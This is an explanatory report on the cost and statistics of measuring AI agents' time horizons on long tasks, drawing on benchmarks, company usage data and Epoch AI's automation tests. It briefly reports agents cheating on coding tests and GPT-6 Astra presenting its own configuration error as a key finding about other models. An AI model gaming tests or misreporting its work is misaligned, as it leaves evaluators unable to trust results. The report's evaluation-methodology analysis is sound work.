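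Running the agents used to cost little by comparison. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, and their runs last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An evaluator can learn little under such limits about how agents perform on tasks that take people weeks, because an agent may run out of money while it could still make progress. The table gives some 2026 prices.

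| What the evaluator pays for | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One task at the usual benchmark limits | $1–$10 | minutes to hours |
| Opus 4.7 rebuilding gotree once | $251 | 14 hours |
| One run on one of MirrorCode's largest programs | $2,600 | 19 days |
| One run of every task in LoopsBench | $11,354 | not given |

LoopsBench is a set of large coding tasks, which can involve writing 26,800 lines of code, according to *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026). That paper studies agents that divide programming work among copies of themselves. The study had to test many configurations, and ten full runs would have cost over $113,000, so it used a quarter of the tasks from LoopsBench and three similar benchmarks.

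The two MirrorCode prices are a useful range for budgeting a suite of long tasks.

| Suite | Runs | At $251 a run | At $2,600 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 tasks, three runs each | 93 | $23,000 | $242,000 |
| 31 tasks, six runs each | 186 | $47,000 | $484,000 |
| 89 tasks, one run each | 89 | $22,000 | $231,000 |
| 89 tasks, six runs each | 534 | $134,000 | $1.39 million |

Timing people on 89 tasks of 40 hours each costs about $2.1 million in base pay, which is still more than the cost of testing a single agent. But evaluators pay for the human times only once, and they pay for new runs every time they test a new agent. At the highest price in the table, testing two agents would cost more than timing people on all 89 tasks.

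If a task costs $20,000 to prepare and results follow the one-third pattern, the earlier budget formula gives about six runs per task if each run costs $251, and about two if each costs $2,600. If the task costs $48,000 and each run costs $2,600, the formula gives about three runs, which is the number Epoch AI uses.

#### What happens during an evaluation

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, so that its staff can choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For an open-weight model, they also need to find a company that serves it correctly and doesn't store the private tasks. METR then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs.

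Those runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and staff have to restart the affected runs. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish. Language models and keyword searches flag runs to review for cheating, and staff look for more by hand.

Restarts are a much bigger problem when each run lasts for weeks. Suppose the equipment fails at a constant average rate of λ times a day and every failure sends the run back to the start. A run that needs T days of uninterrupted work then takes on average

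(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

days to finish. With one failure every 20 days, a one-day run takes 1.03 days on average, while a 19-day run takes 32. Saving the state of the run every few hours would remove most of the delay. The evaluator has to save everything the agent depends on, though, including the model's own record of its work, or the resumed run will not be a fair continuation.

Long runs also give reviewers more to read. If a third of 186 runs need review and each review takes two hours, the total is 124 hours of skilled work, or $12,400 at METR's base rate. Two hours may not be enough to follow two weeks of an agent's activity.

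If undetected cheating raises the success rate near the horizon by five percentage points, a slope of 0.6 turns a 12-hour horizon into almost 17 hours. Hidden tests catch some of this cheating. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents exploit their tests, gives each task one set of tests that agents can use and another that they can't see. Its JSON parser task, for example, has 45 visible tests and 178 hidden ones. A program that does well on the visible tests but badly on the hidden ones probably fits the tests instead of the specification.

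SpecBench also avoids human timing, sorting tasks by the length of a reference solution. Tasks under 10,000 lines are "short horizon", and those over 25,000 are "long horizon". Lines are easy to count but difficult to convert to hours. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree implies a rate of about 940 to 8,000 lines a week. At those rates, the 26,800 lines of a LoopsBench task would take between 3 and 28 weeks.

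### Getting more information from few tasks

Evaluators who can't afford more long tasks can try to learn more from each one or use information from other sources. Each method replaces data with an assumption, so its value depends on how well the evaluator can test that assumption.

#### Milestones

An agent that fails on the last day of a month-long project has shown more ability than one that fails in the first hour, but both get the same score if the task is graded pass or fail. The evaluator can instead define milestones and record how far each run gets.

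The benefit depends on how often the agent completes the whole task. Suppose it has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work, as in the half-life curve, and that there are enough milestones to show when it failed. If p is the success rate on the whole task and n is the number of tasks, the variance of the estimated success rate falls from p(1 − p)/n to

(p ln p)²/(n(1 − p))

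| Success rate on the whole task | Pass-or-fail tasks needed to match 100 tasks with milestones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 104 |
| 20% | 124 |
| 5% | 201 |
| 1% | 462 |

Milestones therefore add almost nothing for tasks near the agent's horizon, but they are useful for tasks far beyond it, where pass-or-fail scores are nearly all zeros. An evaluator could build a few month-long tasks before any agent can complete them and track progress on them for a year or more. METR's grades for evaluation designs similarly separate models that all fail.

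Another approach is to split each task into five parts and start the agent on each part with a correct version of the earlier ones. Evaluators can then measure how the agent does on later parts even if it fails an early one. If the parts are equally hard and the agent's results on them are independent, a factor-of-two interval takes 66 tasks instead of 89.

Both calculations assume that success on the parts of a task predicts success on the whole task. Suppose each task has five parts, and an agent passes each part 99% of the time in half the tasks and 75% of the time in the other half. Its average pass rate on the parts is 87%, which predicts that it will complete 0.87⁵, or about 50%, of the tasks. It would actually complete about 59%, because its failures are concentrated in the harder half.

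Starting each part from a clean version causes an error in the other direction, as it does when timing people. If an agent passes each of five parts 95% of the time from a clean start, the predicted success rate for the whole project is 77%. The agent may still fail most complete projects because a poor design in the first part makes the others much harder. The evaluator can check for this by having the agent do a few of the tasks from beginning to end. If its success rate is far below the prediction, the results on the parts don't measure its ability to complete whole projects.

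#### Continuous scores

METR converts the graded scores on RE-Bench tasks to pass or fail. If agents' scores follow a normal distribution and the pass mark is in the middle, the conversion loses 36% of the information about the average score. In that case, 57 tasks with graded scores estimate the average as precisely as 89 tasks with pass-or-fail results. When only one run in ten passes, the conversion loses about two-thirds of the information.

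To use the scores in a time horizon, an evaluator has to convert them to human hours. One way is to record people's scores throughout a long attempt, then find how long they took to reach the agent's score. This requires the same expensive baselines, but it can also use attempts that never reach the pass mark. It works poorly when progress is uneven. For example, people start slowly on RE-Bench, so a score near zero could correspond to ten minutes of work or to two hours.

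The share of tests passed is an easier score to collect, but it can mislead, because a program that passes 90% of its tests may need an afternoon's repairs or a complete redesign. Having many tests also doesn't make up for having few tasks. Under the design-effect formula, the tests of one program count as at most 1/r independent results, no matter how many there are, where r is the correlation between those tests. If r is 0.3, the 178 hidden tests of SpecBench's JSON parser give about as much information as three tests of unrelated programs.

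#### Choosing tasks adaptively

Computer-based school and professional exams often choose each question based on the candidate's previous answers. An evaluator could test agents the same way. If an agent passed an eight-hour task, the evaluator would assign a 16-hour one next, or a four-hour one if it failed. After each result, the evaluator would update the estimate of the agent's time horizon and choose the task expected to reduce the uncertainty in that estimate most.

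For the agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the average task in a suite whose task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours gives only 36% as much information as a task at the horizon. About 83 tasks at the horizon would therefore be as informative as 228 tasks spread this way, which is the number in TH1.1. But TH1.1 has so few long tasks that an adaptive test would soon run out of informative ones. The runs it saves would also be mostly on short tasks, which cost little.

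Cost can even reverse the choice of task length. If the price of a run grows in proportion to human time, one-hour tasks give this agent's evaluator about seven times as much information per dollar as 12-hour tasks. This holds only if the slope is known and the logistic curve is correct from one hour to 12, because the evaluator is again estimating performance on long tasks from performance on short ones.

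Estimating both the horizon and the slope requires a different selection of tasks, because day-long tasks locate the 50% point but only much longer ones show how quickly success declines beyond it. In the standard statistical design, the agent should succeed 82% of the time on half the tasks and 18% of the time on the other half. For this agent, that means tasks of 55 minutes and tasks of 157 hours (nearly four working weeks).

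Adaptive testing also requires knowing each task's difficulty beforehand, usually from earlier agents' results. A new agent with unusual strengths and weaknesses may therefore get a badly chosen set of tasks, such as one that leaves out easy tasks the agent would fail.

A stratified sample is simpler. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* drew a quarter of the tasks at random from each difficulty group, so the sample had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark. If run costs are similar across tasks, this reduces the cost of running LoopsBench from $11,354 to about $2,800. If a benchmark had three equal groups with success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, sampling within groups would remove 43% of the variance of an ordinary random sample. Ten tasks chosen this way would give about as precise an estimate as 17 chosen at random, but the error would still be much larger than with the full set.

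#### Linking long tasks to cheaper tests

Item-response models can also connect different tests. If long tasks and short tests draw on the same ability, thousands of cheap questions can help estimate how an agent would do on projects that take weeks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* already combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents' abilities closely matched METR's horizons, which suggests that linking tests this way can work, at least within a single suite.

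Suppose 31 long tasks estimate an agent's horizon to within a factor of 3.2, and a prediction from cheaper tests estimates it to within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate that is accurate to within a factor of 2.2. Reaching that precision with long tasks alone would take 66 of them, and the 35 extra tasks would cost $420,000 to build at METR's bounty price for 40-hour work. However, if the cheaper tests overstate the agent's horizon by a factor of two, the combined estimate will be about 45% too high, and its interval will not account for this bias.

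A single overall score can hide differences between domains. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reverses on software benchmarks, where Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Predicting software horizons from the overall index would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. Using only software tests would help, but short ones may not depend much on the planning and error recovery that a month-long project requires.

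Making the link also requires agents that have attempted both kinds of test. If every agent fails a task, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty, which is currently the case for MirrorCode's most complex programs. Milestones could help, since partial progress would show which of the unsolved programs are hardest.

Linked scales would be particularly useful when an evaluator replaces its suite. After METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Of the rest, some were no longer available, others needed different software to use tools, and many were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. With a set of tasks common to both suites, METR could place the remaining models on the new scale without running them again. The common tasks would have to stay private, because an improvement caused by training on them would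 look like a difference between the suites.

#### Using finished human projects

MirrorCode shows how much evaluators can gain from work that people have already done. Its public set contains 22 of the 25 programs, each in six languages, for a total of 132 tasks. If results on the same program have a correlation of 0.5 across languages, these count as about 38 independent tasks. If the correlation is 0.74, the value that Qiu's results imply for school mathematics templates, they count as about 28. In either case, adding one more program improves precision far more than adding a seventh language.

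Only some finished software can be scored by exact output, because the program has to do the same thing every time and show all its behaviour in text. These requirements favour compilers and file converters and exclude most software with a visual interface. They also leave out projects where people spent weeks deciding what to build. Researchers therefore need to check an agent's horizon on rebuilt programs against other kinds of long task before applying it to them.

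Recently finished projects are less likely to appear in a model's training data, but each new model is trained on more of them. An evaluator could instead buy private projects from companies, which would make memorisation less likely and add work other than open-source software. But someone would then have to write the instructions, build the scoring and remove confidential information, which would cancel much of the saving.

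## Evidence from agents used on real work

Companies already run agents on work they need done, so records of that work cost an evaluator much less than new test tasks. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is almost the price of one run on MirrorCode's largest programs, and OpenAI pays it whether or not anyone studies the results. But researchers choose which jobs to give an agent, so these records are not a random sample of tasks. Researchers also often help the agent partway through, and they seldom know how long a person would have taken.

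### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes a study of how the company's own staff used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded at their tasks, which OpenAI grouped by how long it estimated a human would take. The company excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome and omitted any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, so the users included people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

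Each of these choices affects the result. With 50 independent sessions and a success rate of 46%, the Wilson interval runs from 33% to 60%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter more. If 30 sessions in 100 were uncertain and 46% of the other 70 succeeded, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A classifier's mistakes can distort a low success rate more than one near 50%. If it wrongly passed 10% of failures and failed 10% of successes, a reported 46% would mean a true rate of 45%, but a reported 13% would mean only 4%.

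A second report with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. It used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The success rates in the first two rows below are from EconoTimes. The other rows come from a logistic curve through those two rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

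| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough, because a two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly. The 80% horizons are especially fragile because they lie far below the shorter band. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, which is 50% longer, even though the agents had done worse.

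Neither band contains a long task. Extrapolating the October curve to 24-hour tasks, three times the upper limit of the data, suggests that an agent would complete about 17% of them without help. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement would be compatible with a 17% success rate without help or a much higher rate with regular human help.

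### Who chooses the tasks and who helps

People tend to give agents the jobs they expect them to finish. Suppose the one-third pattern describes all the tasks of a given length, and researchers recognise half of the impossible ones and keep those for themselves. The agent then succeeds on 60% of the tasks it receives instead of 50%. At a slope of 0.6, that doubles its apparent horizon.

This bias can change over time in either direction. As researchers learn what agents do well, they may delegate more suitable tasks, which would raise success rates even if the agents stay the same. They may also become more ambitious and delegate harder tasks, which would hide real progress. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegated might explain part of the improvement since March.

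Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task. OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers had at first delegated only this kind of coding and then shifted 39% of their delegated tasks to monitoring, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% with no change in the agents. The real mix includes many more types of task, and nothing suggests a shift that large, but an evaluator would need to hold the mix constant to measure the agents' progress.

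Some kinds of work hardly appear in the records. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A success rate on delegated tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would do the work researchers keep for themselves.

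Human help midway through a task also makes an agent's success rate hard to measure. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting those tasks as successes credits the agent with some of the person's work, but counting them as failures, as the November figures in effect do, is too strict because some of the agents would have recovered by themselves. For example, if agents complete 35% of tasks alone and another 35% with help, and a quarter of the helped tasks needed none, the true unaided rate is 44%. At October's slope, that makes the horizon 1.7 times as long as the horizon calculated from the 35% rate. Nobody can tell from a log which interventions were necessary, so an evaluator would have to restart some of those tasks from the point of intervention and leave the agent alone.

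Anthropic uses a different denominator, which is meant to include all of the company's research work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings. Researchers who keep difficult jobs for themselves lower this score instead of raising it. However, a share of work cannot be compared with a success rate. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their four-to-eight-hour tasks, a 35% success rate on the delegated tasks would mean that agents completed 17.5% of all such tasks alone.

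Evaluators also cannot infer task length from how long agents run. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Several agents often ran at once, and the total includes time spent on failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how much human work the agents replaced.

### Naam's comparison with METR's scale

The companies' records seem to give far shorter horizons than test suites do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which he took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam concluded that both the forecasts and the extrapolations from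 METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in real research.

Naam also puts the 80% horizon of the leading model on 1 September at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 were calculated from the same internal figures, the companies' own models had 80% horizons of 6 to 7 hours on METR's scale.

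Those 6 to 7 hours were converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. The logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so the conversion extends to horizons more than five times as long. Critics objected that the index might not be the best basis for the conversion, and Naam responds in an addendum. The objection has some merit, since the overall index can rank models differently from software tests.

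METR's and OpenAI's estimates of human hours may also not be comparable. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could take a METR contractor between 1 and 3.6 hours. That alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. OpenAI's September report describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take, so the size of this correction is unknown.

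Critics also suggested that some tasks may be impossible, which would affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. In real work, a request may rest on a false premise or need access that the agent doesn't have. Suppose 15% of requests at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With October's slope, this divides the measured 80% horizon by eight, but the 50% horizon by only 1.7. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, so its suites contain far fewer impossible ones.

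A fivefold difference in human times and an eightfold effect of impossible tasks would together more than account for the factor of 33. Neither number was measured from OpenAI's records, so Naam's gap could still be real. Agents probably are worse at real work than at METR's tasks. Naam is right that automatic scoring favours clear-cut problems, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Researchers also choose suitable tasks, which makes the internal horizons longer, so on that count the true gap could be wider. But the factor of 33 combines the agents' weakness at real work with differences in how people define a task, an hour and a success.

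Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The rates in the table suggest that this conclusion depends heavily on using the 80% threshold. Between March and October, the fitted 80% horizon grew by less than a third, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. That doubling time is somewhat longer than the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite, and changes in what researchers delegated could account for some of the difference.

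Another objection in Naam's addendum is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam points out that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Google's safety report for the same model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Those findings fit a short internal horizon, but they could also fit a long one if people were still the bottleneck elsewhere.

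### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid the bias in delegation by choosing the tasks first and then giving all of them to the agents. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Each task has a rubric based on the standard expected of an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%.

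Hong and colleagues count a 65% score as a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work if an employee submitted it. The models they evaluated did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only its conclusions would probably have missed the mistake.

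In the November round, Hong tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index, and again none met the employee standard. Like MirrorCode's exact-match rule, that standard requires a model to get everything right. On a 20-item rubric, a model that met each item independently would need to meet about 97% of them on average to have an even chance of a perfect score. A model's average could therefore rise from 65% to 90% with hardly any more tasks becoming ready to automate.

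With only 11 tasks, the range of possible success rates is also wide. If no output met the full standard, the Wilson interval for the share of similar tasks that a model could complete would be 0% to 26%. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Restoring it would change the count from 0 of 11 to 1 of 12, and the interval would become 1.5% to 35%. Removing solved tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but success rates on the remaining tasks will understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

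The rubric scores don't give a time horizon, because that also requires knowing how long the tasks take people. Epoch could collect those times with fairly little extra work by having staff record them as they do these tasks in their normal work. Staff could also grade colleagues' first drafts alongside the agents', without knowing who or what produced each one. People's drafts often need revision too, so this would show how often employees meet the standard themselves.

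### What one large success shows

Some records of real work describe single projects far larger than any test task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines of code.

This proves that agents can do a project of that size with that amount of supervision, which no test suite with a 30-hour limit could have shown. But a single success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, because people rarely write about the ports they abandoned. If agents succeed at 5% of such projects and 50 teams try, there is a 92% chance that at least one team succeeds and can publish the result. Readers don't know whether there were 50 attempts or one, so the published record resembles pass@k with an unknown k.

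The outcome alone also doesn't show how much the engineer contributed. Someone who answers a question every few hours, or notices on the second day that the design is wrong, may prevent a failure that would have ended an unaided run. The success is a joint result of the agents and the engineer, and the human time spent on it includes the engineer's 11 days.

We can only guess how long the whole project would take a human. At the rates implied by Epoch AI's gotree estimate, an engineer would need between 67 and 570 weeks to write 535,000 lines. Even the lower figure may be far too high for a port, since the engineer can read the original code and check the new version against it. We therefore can't place the project on METR's scale with any precision. Like a MirrorCode result, it is better evidence of how well agents can reproduce a program than of how well they can build one of the same size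 from scratch.

### Setting the task in advance

Some of these biases disappear if the evaluator chooses the task and randomly assigns the agents to participants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

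Here human help is part of what METR measures, so it doesn't bias the result. METR also doesn't have to estimate how long the work would take without AI, because it compares two groups working on the same problem. But the pilot used only one task, so it can't show whether the speed-up is similar on other research. The result is also a ratio between two models, not a time horizon for either.

Real work may be most useful to evaluators as a source of tasks. An evaluator could draw jobs at random from a team's list before anyone starts them, save the state of the code, and ask someone who knows the project to estimate how long each job would take a person. Fresh agents could then attempt each job several times without help while the team does it as usual and records its hours. This would save most of the cost of inventing tasks, and the human times would come from work the company is already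 paying for. The evaluator would still have to pay for the runs and for people to judge them. The sample would have to come from the team's whole list, including jobs nobody would think of giving to an agent.
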